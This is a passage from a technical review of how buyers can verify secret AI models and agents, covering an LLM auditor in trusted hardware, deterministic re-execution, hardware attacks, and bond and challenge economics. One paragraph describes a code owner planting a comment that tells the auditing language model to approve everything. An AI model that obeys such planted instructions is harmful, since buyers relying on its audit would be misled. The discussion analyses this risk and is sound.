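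Bicakci presents a design but no measurements. The design uses trusted hardware partly because zero-knowledge proofs seemed impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters, although Sable and FlashProve now handle models of that size.

### A language model that reads the secret code

It can be hard to find a person whom both sides trust to read secret code. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) instead uses a language model inside trusted hardware as the auditor. The owner of the code first hashes every file and sends the auditor the list of hashes. The auditor can then search and open the files, and it aborts if any file doesn't match its hash.

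The buyer's agent breaks a broad question, such as whether the code does what a document describes, into narrow ones. The auditor may open or search files up to 50 times per question, but it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each session is limited to 40 questions, which caps how much the answers can reveal. The auditor and the owner both sign a running record of every request and reply. The auditor also writes a full account of its reasoning, which only the owner can decrypt, for instance to show a court.

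Rowstron tested the auditor on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as secret. He then repeated the audits, giving the buyer's agent a randomly chosen wrong paper.

| Question | Answers with the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | all 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | all 21 no |
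| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

The answers to the first two questions changed with the paper, as they should. The other three questions concern only the code, which stayed the same, yet 18 of their 63 answers (29%) also changed. Rowstron puts the share below 20%, apparently by counting all 105 answers. Five verdicts on cryptography switched between yes and no. He did not repeat the audits with the right paper, so it is unclear whether the wrong paper caused these changes or the answers vary between runs. A buyer should be wary of the answers in either case.

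To estimate accuracy, Rowstron gave the code, the papers and the auditor's answers to Gemini CLI, a coding tool. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, none of them on the first two questions. This is weak confirmation, because the tool and the auditor used the same family of models and may make the same mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. One disagreement concerned a project called StreamBox, where the tool found source files that were empty skeletons. The auditor had correctly answered that the code did not implement the paper, but also that the code seemed complete and tested.

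The auditor did well on a more specific problem. Rowstron had described limits on questions and file requests in a draft of his paper before writing the code for them. When he had the system audit itself, it reported that the limit on questions was missing.

A buyer can therefore use such an auditor for factual questions it can settle by reading particular files, such as whether the planner's code ever sends the order list to a person. A verdict on quality should at most prompt a closer look. The buyer can ask an important question in several separate sessions to see whether the answer changes, but each session also reveals more about the code.

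The experiments provide little evidence about owners who try to deceive the auditor, because they used ordinary public code. An owner could plant a comment that instructs the auditor to approve everything. Rowstron's system cannot prevent this, but the instruction would remain in the signed record, which might deter the owner. However, the buyer cannot read that record unless the owner shows it or a court orders its release. Rowstron also suggests asking the auditor to check for signs of such an attack, but an auditor that has followed a planted instruction may give the wrong answer there too.

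The tests also didn't establish that the code stayed secret. Rowstron emulated the necessary protection because his processor lacked it, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A small open model could run entirely inside the hardware, but he considers such models less capable. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent on calls to the language model.

A clean audit is useful only if the seller runs the code that the auditor read. The attestation for a job covers the built program, but the auditor reads source files, so someone has to build the program from the audited files and confirm that the measurement matches. The auditor also cannot tell how a model behaves by reading its weights, and would have to run the model on tests.

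### Running the job again in private

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted hardware only when someone objects. The customer's request fixes the model, the software versions, the type of GPU and the seed for random choices. An operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the output, and publishes the encrypted file with a signed receipt that contains their hashes.

Anyone can file a challenge during the challenge window. The system then draws a committee from members who have deposited money, and each member starts an attested machine. Several servers hold parts of the decryption key and send them only to machines that pass attestation. Each machine decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares its output with the operator's, byte by byte. If at least two thirds of the committee find a match, the output stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit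 and the majority's output replaces the disputed one.

The comparison works only if the system removes the rounding differences that normally occur between two honest runs. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

Alves and colleagues wrote GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order. The routines add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. They also avoid operations in which parallel threads add their results in whatever order they finish. Every machine has to use the same GPU type and driver version. During testing, faulty memory chips caused some outputs to differ, so the machines also need error-correcting memory.

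In 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs, using a set of 1,000 prompts, every output matched bit for bit. Outputs from an older A100 never matched those from an H100, so the committee needs the same type of GPU as the operator. If buyers and sellers can accept this restriction, a re-run gives a clear yes or no, with no tolerance needed.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest committee member is enough to detect fraud. That member can still be outvoted, however, and the ruling relies on the authors' assumption that honest members hold two thirds of the deposited money. They also list the operator among the parties that never see the customer's request, but the operator has to read the request to run the model unless it uses trusted hardware too, which the protocol makes optional.

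The design aims to hide prompts and outputs rather than weights. A seller could encrypt its weights and release them to the committee's machines in the same way as the request, but every additional member would then be a risk. Any single member who read its machine's memory would expose the weights, even though a correct ruling needs only two thirds of the committee to be honest.

### What the protection costs

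Jin and colleagues found that guardrails and responses took 25 to 38% longer in Amazon's trusted hardware than on an ordinary server. They attribute this to encryption and to the extra software that relays network traffic. The times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are rough. Their server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 (about $8 a month) for a small one that could run the same agent without protection. The protected setup costs more mainly because the program has to fit entirely in memory.

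These figures come from a server without a GPU. For a model running on NVIDIA's protected GPUs, the best figure is from Allen and colleagues, who report an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters. The runs of Alves and colleagues took about 1.8% longer, but they used no trusted hardware, and the extra time came from making the outputs identical. Forough and colleagues list the overhead of protected GPUs for large language models as an open problem, so the seller of a much bigger model should measure it before quoting a price. They report that the alternatives that compute on encrypted data need 100 to 10,000 times the ordinary amount of computation.

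### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have published several attacks on trusted hardware since 2025, most of which require physical access to the server. Intel (2025) responded to three, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek and SC Media reported how TEE.fail affects AMD and NVIDIA products. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another attack in September 2026, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives the manufacturers' reply. Fabricked, described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, requires only control of the server's software, which a cloud company has, and no physical access.

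| Attack | Products | Guarantee lost | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel third-generation Xeon servers | secrecy of protected data | Intel: physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, attestation of NVIDIA GPUs | secrecy of keys, including keys that sign attestations | Intel: out of scope; neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix |
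| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | secrecy and integrity of memory; attestations can be false | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | assurance that memory is up to date; on TDX, attestations can also be false | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

Because of these attacks, it matters who has physical access to the machine. If the seller runs the planner on a server in its own office, it has the access and a motive to forge an attestation, so the wholesaler should put little trust in that attestation. The seller, in turn, doesn't want its model's weights on a machine that a competitor can open. Having a cloud company with no stake in the job run the machine suits both of them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and it proposes that an organisation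 endorse the machine in addition to the hardware's own attestation. The buyer needs this endorsement because a valid signature alone doesn't show where the machine is, and someone with a stolen signing key can produce one anywhere.

A good location doesn't help if the connection goes to the wrong machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection, so that the customer checks a genuine machine but encrypts its data for a different one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A working group at the standards body IETF is adding formal verification to its work on the protocol.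 In the delivery job, an attacker could use the flaw to obtain the seller's weights in step 4 and the addresses of the wholesaler's customers in step 5.

The contract should therefore name the accepted hardware products, the oldest acceptable firmware and the companies that may host the machine. A buyer can then refuse attestations from AMD servers that lack the updates against Fabricked. No update is available against TEE.fail or DDRop, so the contract can only address these attacks by restricting who has access to the server. It should also state what evidence the seller must provide if someone breaks an accepted product during the contract.

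## Setting bonds, rewards and time limits for challenges

Evidence protects a buyer only if somebody checks it. When a result stands unless someone objects, the contract has to make checking worth the effort. The bonds, rewards and time limits it sets determine how many bad results are accepted.

### The Operator protocol

The Operator protocol, first called Horus, is a general design for such a contract. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Horus*, wrote it for agents that delegate work to other agents. It works as follows:

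1. The buyer publishes a task, which consists of an objective, the input data and a set of constraints. The constraints include the permitted methods and the length of the challenge window.
2. Agents that want the job propose a strategy and offer a bond. The buyer picks one of them, the solver, and the network locks its bond.
3. The solver delivers a result together with supporting evidence.
4. During the window, anyone may post a bond and submit an argument that the result is wrong. If nobody does, the result becomes final and the solver gets its bond back.
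5. If someone does, the network selects one or more verifiers, who also have money at stake. They commit to their votes before revealing them and then rule for the solver or the challenger.
6. The ruling opens a new window, in which another challenger can appeal to a new verifier. The process ends when a result or ruling survives a window without a challenge.

In this arrangement, the solver is the seller and the verifier is the arbiter. Shi and Joo limit the protocol to tasks in which a challenger can demonstrate an error at reasonable cost. Some of their examples fit this limit poorly, such as choosing software libraries for a job, where a challenger may object that the solver left out a better library.

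### How large the bond has to be

Suppose a seller labels 10,000 product photographs for $200 and guarantees that at most 1% of the labels are wrong. A challenger can pay people $20 to check 475 of the labels, which would almost always expose a batch from a much worse model.

Let F be the cost of showing an error, P the challenger's estimate of the chance that there is one, and B the seller's bond, which goes to a successful challenger. The challenger spends F in any case and wins B with probability P, so a challenge is worthwhile if

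PB − F > 0, or B > F/P.

With F = $20 and P = 2%, the bond has to exceed $1,000. If the seller is more reliable and P is 0.2%, the bond has to exceed $10,000. A more reliable seller therefore needs a larger bond to attract the same scrutiny.

Many contracts also make the challenger post a bond, B_C, and forfeit it if the challenge fails. The bond adds (1 − P)B_C to the expected cost of a challenge. If the challenger's bond is $100 and P = 2%, the seller's bond must exceed (20 + 0.98 × 100)/0.02 = $5,900.

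That figure applies only if the challenger has to post its bond before it knows whether there is an error. Anyone can check the labels first and post a bond only after finding too many mistakes, so the $100 is at risk only if the arbiter rules incorrectly. When the decisive evidence is inside a hidden model, however, the challenger has to post its bond on suspicion alone, and the higher figure applies.

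Shi and Joo suggest setting the challenger's bond relative to the solver's. A fixed percentage can make matters worse for a challenger who bets on a suspicion. If the challenger has to post 10% of the solver's bond, raising the solver's bond also raises the challenger's possible loss. The challenge is then worthwhile only if P is above about 9%, however large the solver's bond is.

### Why some sellers keep cheating

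Shi and Joo claim that if B > F/P, honesty is the seller's best strategy and correct work is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. This doesn't follow, because the condition leaves out what the seller gains by cheating. Suppose the bond is $1,100 and a bad batch has a 2% chance of being challenged. The seller's expected loss from cheating is $22, which is more than F, so the condition is met. But if using a cheaper model saves $50 per batch, the seller will still cheat.

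Shi and Joo also use the symbol P for different things. In the challenger's calculation, it is the chance that the result is wrong, and in the solver's, it is the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result. In their conclusion, they call it the probability of detecting an error and expect it to approach one as language models improve. If P had its first meaning there, they would be expecting nearly all results to be wrong.

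An inspection game keeps these probabilities apart. The seller chooses whether to cheat, and the challenger chooses whether to check. For a $1,000 bond, a $50 gain from cheating and a $20 check that never makes a mistake, the payoffs are:

| | Challenger doesn't check | Challenger checks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | seller $0, challenger $0 | seller $0, challenger −$20 |
| Seller cheats | seller +$50, challenger $0 | seller −$950, challenger +$980 |

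If sellers are always honest, checking wastes $20, so the challenger stops and cheating becomes profitable. If sellers always cheat, the challenger checks every batch, which makes honesty more profitable again. In the only equilibrium, sellers sometimes cheat and the challenger sometimes checks.

Let q be the share of batches on which the seller cheats and c the share that the challenger checks. The challenger is indifferent between checking and not checking when qB = F, so q = F/B = 2%. The seller is indifferent between cheating and not cheating when cB = G, where G is its gain from cheating, so c = G/B = 5%. Out of 1,000 batches, 20 are bad and the challenger checks 50, so on average it catches one bad batch and misses the other 19.

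This cheating rate is the value of P at which the $1,000 bond just meets Shi and Joo's condition. In this game, the bond exceeds F/P only when sellers cheat more often than they do in equilibrium. If all sellers were honest, P would be zero and no bond would be large enough. Raising the bond to $10,000 cuts the cheating rate to 0.2% but doesn't eliminate it. If sellers gain more from cheating, the challenger checks a larger share of batches, but the cheating rate stays the same.

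Honest mistakes can keep challengers checking. If 3% of batches are defective by accident, a challenger expects to win $30 for each $20 check, so it checks every batch and cheating is no longer profitable. But an honest seller then loses an average of $30 per batch in forfeited bonds and has to add that to its price.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may ignore work in which they expect few errors. They suggest subsidised challengers, who are paid to investigate even if they find nothing. If the bond is $1,000 and cheating would gain $50, these challengers have to check slightly more than 5% of batches to make cheating unprofitable. At $20 per check, this costs about $1 per batch, averaged over all batches.

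A paid checker can also cheat by taking the fee and approving everything unread. Planted errors make this risky. Truebit, a 2017 design by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner for checking computations done outside a blockchain, makes solvers submit wrong answers at random times and pays a jackpot to whoever reports them. For the photographs, the buyer could plant errors in one of every twenty batches it assigns to a checker, and require a $500 deposit that the checker loses if it approves a batch with planted errors. Skipping a check would then save the checker $20 but lose it $25 on average. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and the buyer has to make sure nobody uses the planted labels.

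With random audits, the contract sets how much work is checked instead of leaving that to bounty hunters. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such audits for companies that pay an outside provider to train an open model further. The provider saves the model at regular intervals and commits to the saved copies. A random number, drawn only after this commitment, determines which intervals a committee reruns. If the committee reruns 10 of 100 intervals, it has a 10% chance of catching a change to a single interval and about a 90% chance of catching a change to twenty.

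They also give a more complete condition for the deposit than Shi and Joo. Let p be the chance that an audit catches cheating, η the chance that it wrongly rejects honest work, R the price, L the amount forfeited, G the saved cost, and V any other benefit from cheating that goes undetected. Honesty pays if

(p − η)(R + L) > G + (1 − p)V.

The price counts as part of the penalty because the buyer withholds it when the work fails. False rejections weaken the deterrent because an honest seller may be punished too.

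Suppose the buyer audits 10% of batches with the 475-label test and allows one mistake. A model that errs once in a thousand labels fails this test about 8% of the time, so p is about 0.10 and η about 0.008. With R = $200, G = $50 and V = 0, the seller must risk forfeiting more than 50/0.092 − 200, or about $343. False rejections then cost an honest seller about $4 per batch on average. Allowing three mistakes would nearly eliminate this loss and still catch a batch with 5% wrong labels, but it would let through more batches that only slightly exceed the 1% limit.

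Deposits are much less useful against sabotage. If a competitor would pay the seller $10,000 to spoil a batch, V is $10,000 and the required forfeit rises to about $98,000, so the buyer should check every batch.

On their own task, Su and colleagues report a false rejection rate of at most 1.1% in every configuration they tested, and an overhead of 14.3% compared with unverified training. Their design assumes that most committee members are honest and doesn't protect data during disputes. The committee needs the saved models and the training data, so a seller who needs to keep either one secret can't adopt the design unchanged.

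### How secrecy changes the cost of a challenge

Hiding the model doesn't affect F if the claim concerns a visible output. But a buyer who paid for a particular model and suspects a substitution can't rerun that model, so it has to look for statistical signs of the substitution in the answers.

Suppose an expert charges $500 for this. With P = 2%, the bond has to exceed $25,000. If the expert can prove only half of the substitutions that happen, the bond has to exceed $50,000. Secrecy therefore raises the cost of a challenge and lowers the chance of winning a justified one.

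The contract can reduce both problems by requiring the seller to answer a challenge with a proof that the committed model produced the output. The challenger then only has to send a request and check the proof. If this costs 10 cents, a bond of just over $50 is enough even when P is 0.2%. The seller pays to produce the proof, but the challenger should repay this cost if the proof is valid. Otherwise, rivals could keep demanding proofs, in some cases to try to extract secrets.

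The form of the evidence matters for ordinary outputs too. If a delivery plan lists the arrival time at every stop, a challenger can point to the line where a van is late, and the arbiter only has to check that one step. A contract that requires the plan to include these times makes later challenges easier.

### One stake behind thousands of answers

A service that answers many short questions usually deposits a single stake instead of a new bond for each answer. It may use restaking, in which someone who has already pledged money to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledges the same money again to back another service. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies restaking services that run language models, including EigenAI.

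Let Δ be what the operator saves per answer by using a cheaper model, c the share of answers that auditors rerun, S the stake, and α the fraction of the stake that the operator loses each time an auditor catches the substitution. The usual test is cαS ≥ Δ. With Δ = $1, c = 1% and α = 20%, the stake must be at least $500.

The first time auditors catch the operator, it loses $100 and has $400 left. The expected penalty for cheating on another answer is then only 80 cents, but the operator still saves $1, so the punishment has made further cheating profitable. After ten detections, about $54 remains and the expected penalty is 11 cents. Excluding operators whose stake falls below a minimum hardly helps, because by then they have cheated thousands of times.

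Shang and colleagues show that the stake has to satisfy

cαS ≥ Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ)),

where δ, the discount factor, is roughly the chance that the operator stays in business for another round, which they take to be a day. In the example, δ = 0.95 raises the required stake by about 4%, to $519, and δ = 0.995 raises it by 40%, to $699.

Under three proposed changes, auditors would check more answers when an operator's output or response times look suspicious, an operator with a bad record would lose a larger fraction of its stake, and the stake would remain partly at risk for 200 rounds after the operator asks to withdraw it. The table shows the required stake as a multiple of the reward for one answer, assuming that cheating saves a quarter of that reward and auditors normally check 1% of answers.

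| δ | Fixed penalty of 20% | Proposed mechanism | Fixed penalty of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 130 | 120 | 55 |
| 0.98 | 137 | 114 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 107 | 75 |
| 0.995 | 175 | 100 | 100 |

The first two columns of stakes, from Shang and colleagues, show reductions of 7 to 43%. The last column applies their formula to a fixed penalty of 50%, the most that the proposed mechanism can take at once. The fixed penalty never requires more stake than the mechanism does, so much of the reduction may come from the heavier penalty. A graduated penalty still lets the contract penalize a first failed audit, which may be a mistake, less than later ones.

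For the high audit rates in their simulations, Shang and colleagues calculate a much larger reduction in the stake, from 7.25 to 0.23 times the reward at δ = 0.95. The lower figure can't be right, because an operator that gains 0.25 from one dishonest answer would cheat even if it were certain to lose its whole stake of 0.23.

In the simulations, the best steady cheating strategy earned 13.6% more than honest work under a fixed penalty of 40%, and 6.2% more under the proposed mechanism. For an operator that cheats and then leaves, the gain fell from 13.5% to 9.3%. The paper's summary reports these as reductions of 54% and 31%. The simulations also included a fixed penalty of 50%, and compared with that, the reductions are only 34% and 21%.

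The model assumes an honest verifier and error-free audits, and the security proof covers only operators that cheat at a steady rate. Some of the calibration is also inconsistent. Shang and colleagues put δ at 0.92 to 0.98, but their figures for daily exits and the cost of capital give about 0.985 to 0.995, which makes the problem with fixed penalties worse. They also report that cheating would earn 1.5 to 2.5% extra on the Sertn AVS service, but their formula gives about a tenth of that for the published settings.

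Suspicious behaviour is also harder to spot when a seller has a unique secret model. Shang and colleagues consider agreement between different providers the hardest signal to evade, but it is unavailable when nobody else has the model. Two simpler remedies don't require other providers. The contract can take the whole stake at the first detection, which closes the gap but means a single false alarm ruins an honest operator. Alternatively, it can require the seller to restore its stake to the original level after every penalty before accepting more work.

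### Letting an insurer post the bond

A small seller may do good work and still be unable to lock up $1,000 per job. Hu and Chen (2026) propose in *Insured Agents* that an insurer post the stake in return for a premium. The seller gives the insurer private access to its logs, for example through trusted hardware. The insurer, which has money at risk, can then see how the agent works without the seller revealing this to buyers or competitors.

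A buyer who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. If the insurer denies the claim, the buyer can escalate it. Both sides then post another bond, and an outside verifier decides.

Let L be the buyer's loss, G the seller's gain from cheating, B the escalation bond and F the verifier's fee. S_I is the insurer's stake, S_A is a deductible that the seller loses if it cheats, and V is the value of the seller's future business. Hu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium if

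2L + B > F, S_I ≥ L, and S_A + V > G.

The first condition makes it worthwhile for a buyer to escalate a valid claim, but it counts the loss L twice. A buyer who wins recovers L and ends up with B − F, while one who gives up ends up with −L, so the condition should be L + B > F. The second condition ensures that the insurer can pay.

The third is meant to deter the seller, and it doesn't include the insurer's stake. The stake compensates the buyer, but the seller loses only its deductible and its future business. A new seller with no deductible and no reputation loses nothing by cheating.

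Hu and Chen also assume that the buyer notices every loss and that the verifier never makes a mistake. If only 5% of bad batches are detected, a seller that gains $50 per batch must again stand to lose more than $1,000. The insurer could find more bad batches in the logs, but it has little reason to report a fault that nobody else has noticed, because it would have to pay the claim. A buyer should therefore insist that independent auditors can also see the logs and file claims against the insurer's stake.

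Hu and Chen leave several problems open, including insured sellers that take less care and insurers that collude with sellers. Agents built on the same language model may also fail at the same time, so an insurer that can pay any one claim may be unable to pay a hundred at once.

### Numerai: waiting for the outcome

Some work needs no challengers because later events show how good it was. Numerai is a hedge fund that buys stock market predictions from thousands of data scientists, who keep their models secret. It trades on a Meta Model that combines these predictions. Software agents can also build models and upload predictions, according to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026*.

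According to Numerai's *Staking*, participants may stake the fund's token, NMR, on their own predictions, with a minimum of 0.1 NMR per round. Predictions without a stake receive scores but no weight in the Meta Model. Scoring takes 60 days and up to 64 rounds overlap, so someone who stakes 1 NMR on every round eventually has 64 NMR locked up.

For rounds that open from 6 November 2026, the return on a stake is 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC. NCORR measures how well the predictions matched later stock returns, and NMMC measures how much they added to the Meta Model. With scores of 0.01 and 0.002, a stake of 1 NMR earns 0.08 + 0.064 = 0.144 NMR. A participant can gain at most 200% of the stake and lose at most all of it. From 14 November, a further rule reduces positive payouts for predictions that change a lot between rounds. A model with no history keeps only about 0.025% of its payout, which discourages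 participants from starting again under a new name.

Numerai destroys the NMR that participants lose, so it doesn't profit directly from giving a low score. But it calculates the scores itself. The staking contract checks that each payment matches the results Numerai posted, but it can't check whether those results are correct, so participants have to trust Numerai as the arbiter.

Numerai paid out NMR worth $356,930 in August 2026. In June 2026, the unofficial *Numeraire Tippening Dashboard* showed about 1.27 million NMR staked and about 353,000 destroyed to date. A news item from the crypto exchange MEXC put the assets of Numerai's fund at $550 million and its net return for 2024 at 25.45%. One good year doesn't show that staking improved the predictions, since the fund might have done as well by weighting models by their past scores.

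The stake penalises bad luck as well as bad work, because a model that is run honestly can still predict poorly for 60 days. Staking suits repeated predictions, where luck averages out over many rounds. A wholesaler that buys a single forecast would learn little about the model's quality from the outcome.

### Choosing the terms

A buyer and seller can set their terms in the following order, shown here for the 10,000 labels.

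1. **Estimate the gain from cheating.** Include the saved cost and anything a third party might pay for bad work. If the total is more than any bond the seller could afford, check every job.
2. **Run a trial challenge.** Give someone outside the seller's company a deliberately faulty result, and record how much time and money they need to prove the fault. If it is too much, ask for different evidence before raising the bond.
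3. **Set the audit rate and then the bond.** Auditing 10% of the batches costs $2 per batch and requires a bond of at least $343. Rounding up to $500 leaves some margin for error in these estimates.
4. **Divide the forfeited bond.** If the challenger receives all of it, a seller that expects to be caught can challenge itself through a second account and recover the money. Paying half to the challenger and half to the buyer prevents a full recovery. With a reward of $250, outsiders will spend $20 on a check when they think the chance of an error is above 8%, so they add to the random audits when something looks wrong.
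5. **Decide who may challenge.** Anyone who can see the evidence should be allowed to. If it contains customers' data, the contract can limit challenges to the buyer and a few named auditors, provided that the seller has no control over their other work.
6. **Set the challenger's bond.** It should cover what a failed challenge costs the arbiter and the seller. If the challenger has to act before seeing the evidence, start with a small deposit and require the rest only after the seller has replied, much as Hu and Chen do with claims.
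7. **Set the challenge window.** Start it when the evidence becomes available, and allow at least twice as long as the trial challenge took. At an interest rate of 10% a year, holding the $200 price and the $500 bond for a week costs about $1.30, and for 60 days about $11.50. If a fault can appear only after some event, the window has to extend beyond it. Limit the number of appeals and name a final arbiter, because the Operator protocol has no fixed last round and a rich party could use appeals to delay payment.
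8. **Count unfinished jobs.** A seller that delivers 100 bad batches before anyone checks the first one gains $5,000, which is far more than a single $500 bond. Require a separate bond for each batch, or limit how many can be open at once, and don't release any bond until the window for its batch has closed.

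## Settling a dispute without publishing the model

A bond gives somebody a reason to object, but the arbiter still needs evidence. If the wholesaler suspects that its plan came from a cheaper model than the one it paid for, the evidence is in the seller's files, and exposing those files could harm the seller far more than losing the dispute.

### Publishing the secret when someone objects

Under optimistic confidentiality, the owner of a secret has to publish it or give up the contract if someone challenges a claim about it. Corn and colleagues built their Optimistic Verifiable Claim protocol on this rule, for customers who order 3D-printed parts. The secret is the buyer's design file, which tells the printer how to move. The protocol works as follows:

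1. The buyer publishes a hash of the file, the length of plastic filament the part needs, and the file itself in encrypted form. It can't change any of these afterwards.
2. Printing firms quote prices based on the stated length. The buyer picks one and publishes the decryption key in a form that only this firm can read.
3. The firm decrypts the file and checks four claims: that it received the right key, that the encrypted file matches the committed one, that the file is valid printer code, and that the part needs the stated length of filament.
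4. If the firm accepts, printing starts. If it challenges a claim, the buyer has a fixed time to publish the evidence, and a contract on a blockchain checks it.

The contract returns one of four verdicts. "Valid" means the claim is true. "Inconsistent" means the buyer's evidence doesn't match the hash, and "incorrect" means the evidence matches but the claim is false. If the buyer publishes nothing before the deadline, the verdict is "withheld".

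To measure the filament, the contract follows the file's commands as a printer would and adds up the movements. For the test file, a small model boat called 3DBenchy, this gives 4,020.88 mm. The software that produced the file wrote 3,974.5 mm in the file's header, partly because it left out the filament that primes the nozzle. The contract requires an exact match, so an honest buyer who copied the number from the header would lose the dispute.

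The chosen printing firm receives the file whether or not it objects, so the protocol keeps the file secret only from outsiders. A dispute gives the firm no new information, but it permanently reveals the file to everyone else.

For the boat, a file of 6.41 MB, Corn and colleagues calculated the following costs on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains.

| Blockchain | No dispute | All four claims disputed |
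|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $7,207, up to 9 hours | $49,660, up to 57 hours |
| Arbitrum | $288, 3 minutes | $1,988, 19 minutes |
| opBNB | $2.87, 2 minutes | $19.73, 13 minutes |

Setting up the four claims costs $1.51 on Ethereum. Nearly all the rest of the undisputed cost comes from posting the encrypted file, and in a dispute the contract has to process every byte again, so the cost grows with the size of the file. At one byte per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters is about 32 GB, roughly 610 times the size of the largest file in the calculations. At the same rates, posting its encrypted weights on Ethereum would cost about $34 million and take more than a year. On opBNB it would cost about $13,600 and take a week, and a full dispute would bring the total to about $119,000 and six weeks.

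Those sums pay only for simple scans of the file. To settle a process claim, the contract would also have to run the model, which takes far more computation. *opp/ai* (Conway et al., 2024) estimates that multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, would use over 3 billion gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, while a whole block of transactions can use only 36 million.

The contract handles the file in pieces, and a badly chosen piece size can also make a dispute impossible to settle. On Ethereum, a piece of about 15 to 47 KB is small enough to upload but too large for the filament check, so the dispute runs out of time and ends as "withheld". A printing firm should check the piece size, which is public, before bidding.

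### Challenging a claim to obtain the secret

Corn and colleagues use the term "IP probing" for a challenge made only to force the owner to publish. In their setting, the printing firm already has the file, so it has little to gain from such a challenge. Someone challenging a hidden agent doesn't have the weights and would get them if the owner published them.

Suppose a rival values the seller's model at $50,000. It buys a batch of labels, challenges the claim that the advertised model produced them, and expects to lose. It forfeits its bond B_C but keeps a copy of the model, so the bond deters it only if B_C is about $50,000. Honest challengers have to post the same bond. With a 2% chance of a fault and a $20 check, the condition for a worthwhile challenge then requires the seller's bond to exceed

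(20 + 0.98 × 50,000)/0.02 = $2,451,000.

Nobody will lock up $2.45 million to sell labels for $200.

Even these bonds deter only a rival that knows the claim is true. At $2,451,000, an honest challenger that puts the chance of a fault at 2% breaks even on average. A rival with the same estimate also breaks even on the bonds, and gets the model for free. No choice of bonds solves this, because any bonds that make an honest challenge worthwhile make the same challenge even more attractive to someone who wants the secret. Several rivals could also split the cost of one challenge, since they could all read the result.

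A contract that lets anyone challenge should therefore never settle a challenge by publishing something valuable. If a dispute revealed only information worth $10 to a rival, a challenger's bond of $10 would be enough to deter the rival from challenging just to get it, and the seller's bond would have to exceed only $1,490.

Corn and colleagues accept that no contract can distinguish a probe from a sincere challenge. Their protocol lets only the chosen printing firm challenge, and the buyer can keep the file off the blockchain by accepting the verdict "withheld" and losing the contract.

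Limiting who may challenge works for the buyer of a printed part because the buyer chooses the firm. A seller of delivery plans usually serves anyone who pays, so a rival can buy a $20 plan to gain the right to challenge. The limit also excludes outsiders, who might find faults the customer missed.

Withholding the model protects the secret, but an honest seller that withholds gets the same verdict as a dishonest one that knows the check would fail. If a seller that withholds its model loses only the contract, one that has switched models will withhold every time and try again with the next customer. If it also loses its bond, challengers can make money from honest sellers. With a $500 bond, half of which goes to the challenger, each challenge against a seller that refuses to publish its model earns $250, whether or not the seller did anything wrong.

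The owner may have to withhold the evidence even if the secret isn't worth much, because the protocol requires the owner to send the evidence to the contract and pay the transaction fees. If the dispute takes place on Ethereum and the printing firm challenges all four claims about the boat, the buyer has to spend about $42,000 to prove them. Corn and colleagues leave compensation and penalties to the marketplace that uses the protocol.

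### Narrowing the dispute to one step

The arbiter often doesn't need the whole secret. Suppose the wholesaler wants to contest van 3's fourteenth stop without showing the arbiter its customers' addresses. The seller has committed to the plan line by line, including the arrival time at every stop. The wholesaler recomputes the times and agrees with the seller up to the thirteenth stop, which the van reaches at 11:17. The seller then opens only the lines for stops 13 and 14. The arbiter adds ten minutes for unloading and fifteen for driving, and gets 11:42 instead of the seller's 11:29.

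Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, in the early 2010s. If two parties run the same computation from the same starting point and get different results, there must be a first step at which they differ. The referee compares the parties' commitments to find that step, then recomputes it.

The search is short even for a long computation. The boat's file has 173,351 lines. If the buyer and the printing firm each commit to the running total of filament after every line, the referee can compare their totals at the halfway point. If the totals match, the disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this finds the disputed line in at most 18 rounds. The contract then reads only that line of printer code and the printer's settings at that point, so most of the design stays private. Corn and colleagues suggest a challenge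 over several rounds as future work, mainly to make disputes cheaper.

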